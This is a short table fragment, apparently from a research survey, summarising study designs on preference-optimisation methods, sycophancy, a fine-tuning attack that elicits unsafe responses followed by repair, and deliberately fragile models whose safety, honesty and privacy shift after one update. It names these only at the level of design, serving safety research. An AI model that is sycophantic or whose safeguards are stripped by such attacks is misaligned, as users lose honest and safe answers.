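| Janiak and colleagues | PPO, DPO, KTO, ORPO | SFT starting model, source datasets | Separate reward model for PPO | Safety, factuality and style on familiar and new data |
| Chen and colleagues, sycophancy | Allowed objectives and data | Model, benchmarks, training time per method | Methods found by each search | Share of the gap closed on the optimised benchmarks |
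| Zhang and colleagues | Loss and adapter type | Models and harmful questions | Learning rate; rejected responses only for DPO and ORPO | Unsafe responses and general ability after attack and repair |
| Bakman and colleagues | Ordinary or deliberately fragile starting model | The later update | Small differences in behaviour before the update | Safety, honesty and privacy before and after one step |
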